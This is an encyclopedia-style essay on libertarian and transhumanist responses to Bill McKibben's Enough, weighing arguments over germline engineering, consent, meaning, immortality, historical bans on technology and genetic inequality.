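# Transhumanist and libertarian critiques of Bill McKibben's Enough

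## What McKibben argued in Enough and who answered him

The American environmentalist Bill McKibben published *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* in April 2003. He was already well known for *The End of Nature* (1989), one of the first books to explain global warming to general readers. In *Enough*, he argued that societies should refuse inheritable genetic changes to humans, robots more intelligent than people, molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, and the pursuit of physical immortality. Defenders of these technologies replied over the next two years in magazine articles and books.

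Much of the dispute concerns the difference between two kinds of genetic change. Somatic gene therapy alters genes in a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Germline engineering alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations do inherit it. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against germline engineering, considers it by far the more consequential of the two. Doctors could in principle use either kind to treat disease or for enhancement, which means using technology to raise human capacities above the normal range. The US National Academies object in *Human Genome Editing* (2017) that the word "enhancement" already implies an improvement. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits.

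McKibben joined a years-old argument. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy warned that the products of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. He called for relinquishment, a deliberate collective decision not to develop a technology. Two years later the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* that biotechnology endangered the human capacity for moral choice. A small and confident movement took the other side. In *Design-a-kid* (2003), an article close to the book, McKibben describes a 1999 convention of the Extropians, a Californian group, at which their leader Max More read out a letter to Mother Nature listing her mistakes and proposing seven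 amendments to the human constitution. The World Transhumanist Association looked forward to "posthumans", defined in a passage quoted by The Wilson Quarterly's *Humanity 2.0* as beings whose capacities so far exceed present ones that they are no longer "unambiguously human". The association held its first national conference at Yale in June 2003, two months after *Enough* came out, and according to Hayes, an opponent, it had chapters in more than 20 countries.

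### The argument of the book

McKibben begins with a marathon he ran in Ottawa at 41, hoping to finish in three hours and twenty minutes. By about mile 23, as he retells it in *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy* (2003), he knew that training alone would not get him to the end. The time he hoped for was unremarkable, but he valued that the effort was his own. The rest of his case depends on this picture of a good life, in which people find meaning by testing their limits.

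He then argues that more technical power now brings comfortable people little benefit. Societies have reached "a technological saturation point, past which we will hit radically diminishing returns", he writes in a passage Gunning quotes in *Future Fear*. He is referring to the West, where he thinks most people already live long enough and own enough. He does not think the sick and the hungry have enough, but he holds that present knowledge and ordinary scientific progress can help them. Cures, he says in a line quoted in The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, "don't require a posthuman future". A critic who cites uncured diseases must therefore also show that the cures require the particular technologies he would refuse.

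Inherited enhancement troubles McKibben most because he thinks it would remove the last source of meaning in modern lives. In his account, the car pulled people out of their local communities, television cut them off from their neighbours, and mass divorce unsettled the family. Little remained except the individual self, which engineering would also put in doubt. In *Enough* he imagines a sixteen-year-old girl who is unaccountably happy. She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome that her parents bought may be raising her serotonin, a chemical that affects mood. If they also paid for more intelligence, she cannot be sure that even her doubts are hers. Chessa (2004), in a review of *Enough*, quotes a related passage about pride, in which a daughter designed for good grades works hard for them and still cannot feel that she earned them.

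McKibben admits that parents already shape their children, but he says that children grow up largely by reacting against that influence, and that nobody can rebel against the proteins their own cells produce. In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, an exchange with Bailey, McKibben calls the antidepressant Prozac a blessing and points out that some patients take breaks from it, while an engineered child could not take a break from the inserted genes. Some researchers had proposed on-off switches for such genes, but McKibben cites the biologist Leroy Hood's opinion that engineers could not make all of the more complicated traits reversible.

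McKibben's argument here depends on how firmly inserted genes would fix a temperament or a talent. He concedes that genes work less simply than the standard models assumed. *Me and My Double Helixes* (Talbott, 2003) quotes passages in which he then cites studies of twins raised apart and estimates that heredity accounts for half or more of the variation in human intelligence. He infers from this partial influence and the technology's rapid progress that reliable engineering of such traits is a matter of time. That inference is a stretch, and his critics attacked it, including some who shared his alarm.

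McKibben thinks reluctant parents could not hold out for long, if at all. He compares them to baseball players when steroids arrived. The first users had a choice, but those who came later felt they had to keep up. Once such an arms race begins, he predicts in a line that Gessert quotes, "there won't be moral decisions, only strategic ones". Parents who held back might look neglectful, while those who took part would find their purchase going out of date. A couple returning to the clinic five years later would be offering their second child better upgrades, and their first would be, in McKibben's comparison, a Windows 95. Each family would act sensibly given what the others were doing, but no child would end up ahead. *Posthuman Enough?* (Norgaard, 2004) reports that the molecular biologist Lee Silver, who expected genetic enhancement to come whatever anyone did, acknowledged the prospect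 of a genetic race that no one wins in an afterword to his own book, *Remaking Eden*. The problem is worst for advantages that depend on rank, such as height or exam results, whereas a child with a stronger immune system is better off whatever the neighbours' children have.

Poorer families could not enter the race at all, and here McKibben adopts Silver's forecast almost entirely. Silver imagined that by 2350 a tenth of the population might be "GenRich", with enhanced genes and control of the economy and the media, while the other nine tenths remained "Naturals". By 2600 humanity might have split into four species. These dates are guesswork, but the mechanism would not need centuries to operate. In VOA's *Author Bill McKibben*, a radio interview, McKibben says that in a world already so divided, enhancement would make the divisions of wealth and power biological. He doubts that political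 equality could survive once people stopped believing that humans are in fact equal.

McKibben treats robotics and nanotechnology as a further threat and as a reason to find enhancement pointless. While geneticists work to make people cleverer, roboticists are building machines that will be cleverer still, and nanotechnologists hope to satisfy every want at the push of a button. "What, in other words, are we being enhanced for?" he asks. He also discusses the "gray goo" scenario, in which self-copying machines consume the living world, but his deeper worry is that the technologies might work as advertised and leave people nothing to strive for. Immortality would complete the process, and it fills him "with blackest foreboding" because he believes that only an ending gives one moment more weight than another.

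McKibben's last argument is that people can refuse enhancement, which its advocates often call inevitable because humans always push forward. In *Design-a-kid*, he answers them by comparing people with the beavers behind his house. A beaver that hears water trickling out of its dam will plug the leak. People build far bigger dams, but they have also campaigned against dams, left some unbuilt and dynamited at least one. He thinks this capacity for restraint sets humans apart, and he supports the claim with cases from China, Japan and the Amish that his critics would dispute. He also thought the political moment was favourable, because nobody had yet engineered a human germline, whereas stopping climate change means rebuilding an economy. He told VOA that most European countries had already banned germline engineering, and he expected legislation in the United States eventually, after a long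 public conversation. Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, also wanted a ban. According to The Nation, he proposed one in 2000 so that society would have to repeal it before anyone could go ahead.

### Where McKibben draws the line

Ronald Bailey opens *Enough Already*, his review in Reason, by accusing McKibben of wanting to stop biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics "in their tracks". Finn Bowring's review of *Enough* in The Independent gives a much narrower list of what McKibben would refuse, and McKibben's own statements support Bowring's account.

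| Technology | McKibben's position | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somatic gene therapy | Accepts | Treats an existing patient; needs careful regulation |
| Embryo screening | Accepts | For grave inherited disease |
| Cloning embryos for stem cells | Accepts guardedly | Needs safeguards against anyone growing a clone to term |
| Limited nanotechnology | Accepts guardedly | Excludes machines that copy themselves |
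| Germline engineering | Refuses | Applies to preventing disease as well as to enhancement |
| Cloning to produce a child | Refuses | Would make designing babies easier and likelier |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Refuses | Could spread beyond control |
| Physical immortality | Refuses | Would cut people off from the rest of nature |

McKibben's limit on robotics is hard to find. The Nation notes that he does not want to smash the computers, and Gessert says he stops at the field's "world-destroying potentialities." That names an outcome to avoid but gives an engineer little idea of when to stop.

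McKibben opposes germline engineering even for therapy. In the book, he describes Kathy, a childhood friend who died of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs. He asks whether he would have wanted germline engineering to spare her, and worries that a society that began by repairing lungs would soon be "souping up her brains or regulating her temper". He also writes that "there's no obvious line between repair and improvement", as quoted in Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003). In a Salon interview, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), he was asked about a parent whose children would run a high risk of diabetes. He still rejected the engineering, calling it "the double black diamond ski slope of all slippery slopes".

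McKibben proposes embryo screening instead for truly tragic diseases. A clinic fertilises several eggs, tests the embryos and implants one without the disease gene. Screening would help most couples who carry such a disease. It cannot help when both parents have cystic fibrosis, because all their embryos would have it too, and it helps much less with conditions like diabetes, to which many genes contribute. In a favourable review in The New York Review of Books, Margaret Atwood mistakenly calls screening "somatic gene therapy".

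Critics who accuse McKibben of wanting to halt gene therapy or medical genetics therefore misread him. Those who object that he would forbid the inherited repair of disease describe his position correctly, and his defence of it is weaker than his case against enhancement. He argues that nobody could hold the line against enhancement once such rep, airs were allowed, not that curing Kathy's lungs would have robbed her of a self. Salon's reviewer replied that societies draw and enforce such lines all the time, as when the law treats an abortion at eight months differently from one at three. McKibben himself trusts them to do so with embryo screening, even though, as Chessa observes, he admits that the boundary there between disease and a merely suboptimal trait is murky. He could answer that screening only chooses among embryos a couple might have had anyway, while germline engineering can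 add genes that neither parent carries. That difference would make engineering harder to limit, but it would not show that the law could not limit it.

### The critics

Mainstream reviewers were largely favourable. Atwood called the book "passionate, succinct, chilling", and Norgaard hoped it would become the *Silent Spring* of its time, a reference to the 1962 book that helped launch the environmental movement. The organised case against it came from a few writers who wanted all or much of the future McKibben feared.

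Ronald Bailey was the science correspondent of *Reason*, an American libertarian magazine that favors individual choice and a small state. He covered a public debate between McKibben and Gregory Stock, a UCLA advocate of germline engineering, then argued with McKibben in the magazine and reviewed *Enough*.

James Hughes, a left-wing sociologist and bioethicist, had defended genetic engineering within a radical democratic framework as early as 1996, in *Embracing Change with All Four Arms*. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he set out what he called democratic transhumanism, the position that governments should allow enhancement, regulate it for safety and make it available to everyone.

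Ramez Naam was a computer engineer who had worked on Microsoft's web browser and e-mail software. His *More Than Human* (2005), written for general readers, surveys the laboratory and clinical research that hopes for enhancement were based on.

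## Arguments from principle about freedom, consent, meaning and death

McKibben says enhancement would destroy meaningful choice. Bailey, in his review for Reason, calls that claim "exactly backward". McKibben accepts that genes influence temperament and ability. Bailey replies that if genes program people at all, chance has already programmed everyone alive, so a child loses no freedom when her parents choose her genes instead. He thinks she could even gain some. He defines freedom as the capacity to make choices based on reason, and argues that a healthy, quick-witted child has more choices open to her than a sickly or slow one.

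Talbott, who opposes genetic engineering, made the same objection in the month the book came out. "An entity that can be programmed is already an automaton," he wrote, no matter who or what programmed it. McKibben says a child cannot rebel against an inserted protein, but she could not have rebelled against the natural one either. Talbott and Bailey want opposite outcomes, so their agreement suggests a flaw in McKibben's argument.

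McKibben's best answer to his critics is his choice of traits, which he takes in *Design-a-kid* from the enthusiasts' own examples. Gregory Stock suggested that devout parents might want a child even more resistant to temptation than they are. The geneticist Dean Hamer imagined a couple setting their child's altruism somewhere between Mother Teresa's and a cutthroat chief executive's. These changes would affect what a person wants, whereas a stronger body affects only what she can do. Bailey's claim that enhancement widens choice is convincing for health and general ability but much less so for engineered piety. Still, nobody regards people as robots when chance has made them devout or cheerful.

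### What identical twins show

Bailey accuses McKibben of genetic essentialism, the belief that genes fix who a person is. He cites identical twins, who share all their genes and a womb but correlate only 60 to 70 percent on traits such as intelligence, personality and weight.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between two people whose scores correlate at *r* is 2 × 15 × √((1 − *r*)/π). For identical twins, the gap is about 9 points if the correlation is 0.7 and about 11 if it is 0.6. For two people picked at random, whose scores are uncorrelated, it is about 17. If one twin scores 130 and the correlation is 0.7, the best forecast for the other is 121, and the average error is eight or nine points. Some of the gap between twins is noise in the test, since one person's scores on two sittings would differ by about 5 points on average even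 if they correlated at 0.9.

This is good evidence against essentialism. Two people with the same genes, and usually the same home, still differ a little more than half as much as strangers do, so parents who bought a genome would not be buying a finished child. Bailey points out that genes make proteins in response to schooling, training, infection and diet. "There are no genes for Heidegger debunking," so nobody could inherit a refutation of the philosopher.

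But parents can change a trait without determining it completely. In a later essay, *The Case for Enhancing People* (2011), Bailey himself imagines genes that raise a child's IQ by twenty points, about twice the average gap between identical twins. Such children's IQs would still vary widely with upbringing and luck, but around a higher average. Bailey also cannot take this argument too far, because enhancement would hardly be worth buying if genes mattered little. The twin figures have no bearing on whether a child should mind that her parents chose her genes.

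### Whether freedom needs ignorance

Bailey next argues that if McKibben's kind of freedom depends on not knowing our genes, genetic testing will end it even without genetic engineering. McKibben quotes a 2002 forecast by Craig Venter, a pioneer of genome sequencing, that within five years anyone would be able to afford a readout of their own genome. Bailey welcomes the prospect, because people who know their predispositions can train, take a drug or delay a disease. In the 2011 essay in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics, he describes his own results from the testing company 23andMe, which included a variant that some studies associate with a fourfold risk of substance abuse. He expects that people will eventually understand freedom as the ability to act against such tendencies.

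McKibben could reply that he cares whether someone designed a person's traits, not whether the person knows about them. A girl might learn from a genetic test that she is prone to cheerfulness, but she would not learn that her parents had chosen it. This reply would defend much of the book, but not all of it. In a passage that Chessa quotes, McKibben doubts that kindness is much of an accomplishment once the genes linked to sociability "have been catalogued and manipulated". Testing alone would be enough to catalogue them. Insofar as McKibben worries about people knowing too much about themselves, Bailey is right that the problem would arise even without genetic engineering.

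### Consent and the parent's intention

McKibben writes that "the person left without any choice at all is the one you've engineered." Bailey answers in Reason that nobody consents to being born or to any particular set of genes, so the lack of consent is not an objection to engineering in particular. He adds in a 2011 essay that doctors already vaccinate infants and operate on fetuses with spina bifida, a defect of the spine.

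This rules out requiring actual consent, but parents would still have to justify altering a child's genes. Nobody has done anything to a child who is born with a weak heart by chance, whereas parents who alter her genes act on someone who cannot agree, so it is reasonable to ask whether she would have agreed. Bailey accepts this standard in practice. In the review he bets that no child will regret losing the genes for early-onset Alzheimer's disease. In The New Atlantis he borrows the philosopher Fritz Allhoff's principle that parents may enhance traits that every rational person would want regardless of their plans in life, such as health or intelligence.

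The principle easily covers a stronger immune system. Benjamin Storey (2011), in *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, a reply to Bailey in the same journal, doubts that it covers everything Bailey lists. He argues that not everyone would be better off as a mathematical genius, and that a very powerful imagination is a mixed blessing. He also finds a contradiction in the libertarian case. Bailey holds that nobody has enough access to the truth to impose values on others, yet he would let parents write their idea of a good life into a child's genes. Piety, McKibben's favourite example, fails Allhoff's test because plenty of rational people do not want it.

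The main dispute is whether it matters that a parent intended a trait that chance could have produced. Two girls with the same genome and upbringing would have the same abilities, moods and temptations, even if one got her genome by luck and the other because her parents chose it. On Bailey's definition of freedom they are equally free, and it is hard to see what the first girl could do that the second could not.

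The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought the difference lay in the designed girl's relationship with her parents. In a passage Bailey quotes, he argued that enhancement can tie people to the "rejected, but irreversible intentions of third parties", so that they no longer see themselves as sole authors of their lives. If both girls hate the piano, the lucky one merely has a talent she does not use, while the designed one is refusing a plan that her parents paid for and that she carries in every cell. Bailey responds by citing the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who objected that Habermas never explains why the designed girl should feel less of an author, or why others should think her less free. For Buchanan, judging people by how someone selected their genome is like judging them by whether they come from a noble family.

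Buchanan is right about the engineered child's moral status, but his reply does not address the question of power. Storey points out that no one can choose their own genes, so they are either left to nature or chosen by other people, and engineering means that other people choose. Talbott had come to a similar view after rejecting McKibben's talk of robots. He argued that engineered children would be "the patients of our power", a phrase he takes from C. S. Lewis, but would still have selves that could respond. The parents' intention is therefore a reason to limit what they may choose, more so for temperament and vocation than for disease resistance, but it does not make the child any less of a person.

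Whether an engineered person would suffer from knowing she was engineered is a separate and partly empirical question. Chessa, writing in the Journal of Medical Ethics, takes McKibben to be predicting a crisis of responsibility. Engineered people could take no credit for their successes but would blame themselves for their failures, because they had been given the aptitude and only a lack of will could explain failing. Chessa replies that this harm would come from believing in genetic determinism, not from having been designed. A gifted pianist could already worry that her genes deserve the applause. People do not seem to suffer much from such thoughts now, so Chessa sees no reason to expect that engineered people would.

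That inference is a little hasty, because today's pianist does not have parents who chose her talent. Chessa partly allows for this, saying that parents who design a child are responsible for the result in a way other parents are not, and that their guilt or expectations might weigh on the child. Chessa fairly complains that McKibben only hints at such harms and never works out what intention adds to them. The closest thing to data comes from Bailey, who notes in The New Atlantis that bioethicists once feared in vitro fertilisation would weaken parental love. A study in the journal Human Reproduction later found those families as well adjusted as others. But most of those parents used the procedure to have a child at all, not to choose the child's temperament.

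### Effort and meaning

McKibben also worries about losing "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for being absorbed in a task that stretches hard-won skills. He thinks engineered people would know their limits too well to go looking for them, and jokes that they could consult their "design specs". Bailey replies in Reason that ropes and pitons do not spoil a climb up Half Dome in Yosemite, and that a climber with enhanced strength would find routes hard enough to test her. He sees no danger that the world will run out of difficult things to do.

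As an account of flow, this seems correct, but McKibben's marathon example is about the temptation to stop. He argues that a person designed to be athletic would always choose more speed, and "you won't question yourself at mile 23". He even identifies this inner conflict with consciousness. Bailey's climbing example answers this argument only if the engineers haven't changed the climber's motives. Stronger lungs would leave her as free to turn back as before, but an engineered passion for climbing might not. McKibben also claims, in a passage Talbott quotes, that if his parents had given him faster legs, that alone would have robbed running of its meaning for him. This is hard to defend, since gifted runners already owe much of their ability to their parents and still have to train.

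Other reviewers questioned whether people should look for meaning in striving. Salon's reviewer called McKibben's outlook "somewhat Type-A", or driven and competitive. David Levy, a doctoral student in philosophy who reviewed the book for Metapsychology in 2003, found it too individualistic, because people find meaning in what they share with others. He noted that McKibben quotes Rabbi Jonathan Sacks on love needing space for otherness but doesn't develop the idea. It might have given McKibben a better argument about intention, since parents who select a temperament leave less room for a child unlike themselves.

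McKibben later moved in this direction. In a 2015 essay for Dark Mountain, a project of environmentally minded writers, he returned to Lee Silver's imagined immortals, who spend their lives asking why the universe exists and what consciousness means. In the extract published as *@billmckibben vs the Cult of the Singularity*, he finds those questions "profoundly uninteresting" next to asking how someone is feeling, or "do you think you could ever love me too". His argument now rests on care between people rather than personal achievement. Bailey's example of the climber does not rebut this version, but this version is also a weaker argument against enhancement, because McKibben gives no reason to think that healthier or cleverer people would stop asking how others feel or whether they are loved.

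The philosopher Russell Blackford, in *Humanity Enhanced* (2014), considers *Enough* needlessly alarmist. He thinks the challenge to liberal democracies comes from fear of genetic technologies, not from an urgent need for strict regulation. On meaning, he argues that people today are badly placed to predict what will satisfy people who grow up in very different surroundings. This argument counts equally against McKibben's confidence that meaning would vanish and Bailey's confidence that joy, hope and love will carry on as before.

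Blackford gives the uncertainty more weight in *Destiny and Desire* (2021). Radical enhancement would change the values by which people later judged it, so their later approval might not settle whether it was a good idea. He remains sympathetic to enhancement but sees some reason to proceed in small steps. McKibben noticed the same difficulty in 2003, when he wrote that engineered people would not necessarily want to be liberated from their programming.

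### Death as an option

Bailey's answer on immortality relies on this kind of later approval. He argues in Reason that if immortality is a problem, it is "a self-correcting problem", because people who find endless life empty can end it. Those who carry on, he says, must have found enough pleasure, love and meaning to make it worthwhile. He adds that longer lives will arrive before endless ones, so people can learn as they go.

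In *Passing On*, a Creative Nonfiction essay adapted from *Enough*, McKibben argues that endless life would make every moment alike and leave no room for sacrifice, by which he chiefly means the everyday heroism of raising a child who will replace you. He concedes that meaning may survive a gradual lengthening of life, but argues that it would not survive the loss of the outer limit, which he puts at 120 years at most.

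Because of this concession, McKibben does not have to say yes to a question by the political philosopher Michael Sandel that Bailey quotes in 2011. If longer lives erode the virtues, Sandel asked, were people more virtuous when they lived to 48 on average? But McKibben still has to explain why a fixed limit matters so much, since treatments to stop ageing would not prevent deaths from accidents and violence. People without a maximum age would still not know how long they had. The endlessly flat future he describes would require people who could not die, which is more than Bailey is defending.

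Bailey's argument has gaps too. Someone who goes on living has shown that she prefers life to death, but most people fear dying, and her preference does not show that her life means as much as a shorter one would have. Her option to die also cannot correct harms to others. McKibben quotes Michael West, the head of a company that cloned human embryos, whose solution to overpopulation was "to limit new entrants to the human race" and let those already alive carry on.

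In The New Atlantis, Bailey does address the effects on society. He accepts that people have fewer children as lives lengthen, and thinks this might relieve any crowding. He also expects the young to start their own institutions instead of waiting for their elders to die, as Bill Gates did when he launched Microsoft at 19. These predictions about consequences are reasonable, but the individual's right to die does not establish them. Bailey repeats much of the review's passage on immortality almost word for word, but now calls the problem "correctable" instead of "self-correcting". The new word is easier to defend, because a correctable problem may still need someone to correct it.

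McKibben also feared that immortality would divorce people from the rest of creation. Bailey had asked in the review why anyone would want to stay married to nature, "an inconstant wife" who sends birth defects, earthquakes and famines. He repeated the line in *Liberation Biology* (2005), his scientific and moral case for biotechnology, but changed "wife" to "spouse". Storey quotes it and objects that nature also supplies everything people eat. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, he describes the world as "simultaneously inviting and threatening". That description is fairer than Bailey's, but it does not show that people should accept ageing, because being grateful for what nature provides does not oblige them to accept the harm it does.

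Storey's better argument concerns character. Bailey expects longer-lived people to have more time and energy for love, art and virtue. Storey replies that a person's orientation is what matters, because people enjoy the highest goods only when they forget themselves, which is hard for someone intent on postponing death. His example is the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who in Tocqueville's account wore himself out before forty in the search for truth. Storey's argument is plausible for people who spend their days on treadmills and at the pharmacy, as he imagines them. It would apply much less to people with a reliable treatment for ageing, who might think about their health less than people do now.

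## Historical precedents, inequality and who should decide

McKibben wants societies to refuse these technologies, so he has to show that societies can do so. *Enough* gives three examples: Ming China abandoned its ocean-going fleets, Tokugawa Japan restricted guns, and the Amish still reject much of what their neighbours use. Bailey thinks the first two show only what despots can impose, and that the third supports Bailey's own position.

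### Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Amish

Between 1405 and 1430, by McKibben's dates, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led at least seven voyages, some as far as Arabia and Somalia, with about 300 huge ships and nearly 30,000 people. McKibben says later emperors burned the fleet, destroyed its records and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. "A great people turned its back on a promising technology," he writes, in a passage Bailey quotes in Reason. Bailey replies that China's rulers, not its people, made that choice to protect their hold on power.

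Historians generally agree that the court decided to end the voyages, but they give more ordinary reasons. The voyages were expensive, the Mongols threatened the northern border, and many officials resented the eunuchs who ran the fleet. Chinese merchants went on trading overseas, often illegally, so the decision looks more like cancelling a government programme than relinquishing a technology.

McKibben says Japan outlawed firearms for two centuries because the samurai found them crude and "any peasant could use one". Bailey answers that this is "precisely the point", since a warrior class had every reason to keep such an equaliser from the people it ruled. The ban was also less complete than McKibben suggests. The Tokugawa government licensed and limited guns, but lords kept arsenals and villagers used guns to drive off boar and deer. A long peace gave people little reason to improve them.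 Still, Japan shows that a government can hold back a weapon for generations, at least when it has few foreign rivals.

The Amish are Bailey's favourite case because they live in an open society, decide among themselves which technologies to accept, and leave everyone else alone. He invites McKibben to do the same. But Amish practice is more collective than Bailey allows. A local church decides for all its members whether they may have a telephone at home, and baptised adults who defy the rules can face shunning. The Amish decide together because they believe one family's car changes life for the families around it, which is close to McKibben's view. McKibben, however, wants a rule for everyone, while the Amish make no rules for outsiders.

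A better precedent appears in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, Bailey's review of *Citizen Cyborg*. He complains that Germany, France, Sweden and Britain outlaw genetic modification, cloning and stem cell research. The list is too sweeping, since Britain already licensed stem cell research and therapeutic cloning, but elected governments had banned germline engineering. Bailey cites these bans to warn Hughes against trusting social democracies with biotechnology, yet they also show McKibben's readers that free societies can reject a technology. They don't show whether a ban would last once the procedure worked, because these countries were giving up something nobody could yet do safely.

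### Kurzweil's argument about bans

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already raised a practical objection to relinquishment in *Promise + Peril* (2000), a reply to Bill Joy. He accepts that self-copying technologies are dangerous, and says he helped alert Joy to the risk, but he rejects Joy's remedy. He argues that engineers in every field are making things smaller, so there is no single nanotechnology project to cancel. A ban on the whole field, he says, would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

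Kurzweil prefers what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another is a ban on machines that carry their own copying instructions. Machines would instead have to request the instructions from a secure central server, which could block the request.

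He is somewhat reassured by the record of computer viruses, which he estimates do less than a tenth of one percent as much harm as computers do good. He admits that they rarely kill anyone, but expects people to defend themselves much harder against something that does. They probably would, but a defence that usually works is not good enough if one failure could be catastrophic.

Kurzweil's argument is weaker against McKibben than against Joy. McKibben would allow limited nanotechnology but not self-replicating machines, which is close to the Foresight guideline. His ban on germline engineering is also fairly narrow, since it would stop a procedure in fertility clinics but not genetic research or the treatment of patients. The argument is strongest against his position on robotics, which is vaguer.

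Terrorists also have little reason to want more intelligent children, so a germline ban is more likely to fail because parents can travel abroad for treatment. Hughes, in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (2009), gives the example of Italy, which restricted fertility treatment in 2004. Women who could afford it then went to more liberal parts of Europe. He concludes that national bans on enhancement would penalise only the poor. This is a problem for McKibben, who opposes enhancement partly for the sake of equality. He could answer that an imperfect ban would still weaken the arms race, because parents would feel less pressure if only a few children in a school were enhanced, but those few would be the children of the rich.

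### Private choices that affect other people

McKibben argues that societies should settle these matters through politics. "We will have to choose," he writes. Bailey replies that nobody has to choose for anyone else. He argues that decisions about birth, disease, life and death "are personal questions" and that other citizens should have no vote on them.

Bailey defends this in his review of *Citizen Cyborg* by appealing to the Enlightenment, whose thinkers tried to keep questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of government. He also reminds Hughes that elected representatives, not corporations, ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans in the name of eugenics. That is a serious warning about letting majorities control reproduction, though forcing an operation on someone is worse than forbidding one. He is less fair when he links McKibben's description of humanity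 as "one large individual organism" to ideologies that killed tens of millions, since McKibben was asking for legislation in a democracy.

McKibben answers the private-choice argument by arguing that some choices change the world for people who don't make them. His example is television. A family can put its set away, but "you still live in a TV society", he says in a line quoted in *Enough Is Not Enough*, by Russell Moore, an evangelical theologian. That is true, but it isn't enough to justify a ban. Parents who hire tutors also put pressure on their neighbours, and few people would make tutoring illegal.

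Whether the pressure to enhance justifies a limit depends on the enhancement. In a 2004 interview with the writer Jamais Cascio, reproduced with Ford's *The Next Digital Divide* (2005), Hughes imagines a genetic change that doubles the lifespan of mice but carries a 1 percent risk of an earlier death. He would offer it to the public and let people decide. A family that accepted the risk could benefit whatever other families did. A treatment for height might carry the same risk, but parents might buy it only to make their child stand out. If every family buys it, the children keep the same rank order and one in a hundred may die early without any benefit. Every family could then prefer a rule against the treatment, even though each would buy it if there were no rule. This is the strongest form of McKibben's steroid argument, and Bailey's review does not answer it. But it supports limits on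 competitive enhancements, not a ban on all germline engineering.

Bailey's principle also fails where a technology could physically harm bystanders. The Amish could refuse to build self-copying machines and still be killed by someone else's. Hughes agrees that we should be cautious about releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, but he thinks people's right to control their own bodies and reproduction outweighs vaguer worries about society. He says that if regulators had applied such caution to organ transplants in the 1970s, surgeons might only now be trying the first ones.

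The same reasoning fails when Hughes applies it to sex selection. He calls the social effects of unbalanced sex ratios in India and China "largely hypothetical", but China's 2000 census had already found about 117 boys born for every 100 girls. Private decisions had produced a shortage of women that no family could escape by declining to take part. Hughes is more persuasive when he points out that restricting ultrasound and abortion takes choices away from women and leaves girls in families that did not want them.

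Parents might also lose the freedom to refuse enhancements for their children. A hostile reviewer for Betterhumans (2005) quotes Hughes as writing in *Citizen Cyborg* that "we are obliged" to create enhanced children once the enhancements are safe and available. The economist Frank Forman, a more sympathetic reader, says in *Transhumanism's Vital Center* (2005) that Hughes generally supports parents' right to refuse but expects pressure on those who do, perhaps from the state. So although Bailey can promise that libertarians would leave McKibben's family alone, he can't speak for everyone who favours enhancement.

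### Bioconservatives and bioLuddites

In a passage from *Citizen Cyborg* that Forman quotes, Hughes dismisses the "vacuous assertions" of Fukuyama and McKibben that people are all biologically equal. He argues that much social inequality has a biological basis and that enhancement could correct it. The criticism does not apply to McKibben, who attributes half or more of the variation in intelligence to heredity. McKibben claims that people are alike enough to believe in political equality, and that engineering could end that.

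Hughes says that twentieth-century politics divided people over economics and culture, and that the new century would add a third division, biopolitics. Transhumanists stand at one end of it and their opponents, whom he calls "bioconservatives" or, more rudely, "BioLuddites", at the other. In his 2009 account, right-wing bioconservatives want to protect religious authority and fear spiritual pollution, while those on the left worry, "at least putatively", about equality, liberty and the public good. He lists McKibben, whom he describes as a "liberal writer", on the left.

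In his essay, Moore says he could hardly imagine having less in common with McKibben, whom he describes as something of a 1960s hippie, but he found himself "saying 'Amen' an awful lot". He particularly liked McKibben's question, "Whom would you worship as your creator if your genes came from Pfizer?" But his reasons differ from McKibben's. McKibben ends the book by calling the world, with all its cruelty, enough, and Moore replies that it clearly isn't, because people need redemption.

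The label "bioconservative" also fits McKibben only in part. Hughes's scheme covers disputes over embryos, reproduction, disability, lifespan and control of the brain. McKibben takes the bioconservative side on germline engineering and immortality, but he accepts embryo screening for grave diseases, guardedly accepts cloning embryos for stem cells, and calls Prozac a blessing. Many religious conservatives would reject both the screening and the cloning outright.

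"Bioconservative" is therefore a fair description of McKibben's views on enhancement, but his other views shouldn't be inferred from it. "BioLuddite" is mostly a way to dismiss him. The Betterhumans reviewer quotes Hughes as saying that bioLuddites reject "liberal democracy, science and modernity", which is plainly untrue of McKibben. Hughes (2006) places *Enough* among the works of "extreme ecologists and romantic Luddites" and summarises it as saying that progress of every kind has gone far enough, but McKibben wanted ordinary medical research to continue. The bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn, who liked *Citizen Cyborg*, complains in her *Review of Citizen Cyborg* (2005) that Hughes spends too much time "bashing" people who are wary of technology. Since Hughes also wants the state to monitor and regulate technology, she thinks he has more in common with the moderates among them than he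 admits.

Bailey agreed with Hughes that this division would replace the old one between left and right, and Reason (2012) still described an uneasy "bioconservative" alliance across party lines nine years after *Enough*. In *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, an interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024), Hughes says his big mistake in *Citizen Cyborg* was to expect a separate politics of technology. He now thinks attitudes to genetic engineering and artificial intelligence closely follow people's existing views on religion, sexuality, gender and nationalism. If he is right, McKibben and Moore were unusual allies and did not mark the start of a new political bloc.

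### Who would get the benefits

Bailey answers McKibben's fear of a genetic divide by pointing out that people have never been equal in strength, looks or intelligence. He argues that they deserve equal treatment because they are moral agents who can tell right from wrong, an ability that does not depend on IQ. Reason's *Created Equal?* (2003), published for Independence Day, put the same challenge to McKibben. In a reply to Fukuyama, Reason also observed that tyranny and slavery were common before anyone was enhanced.

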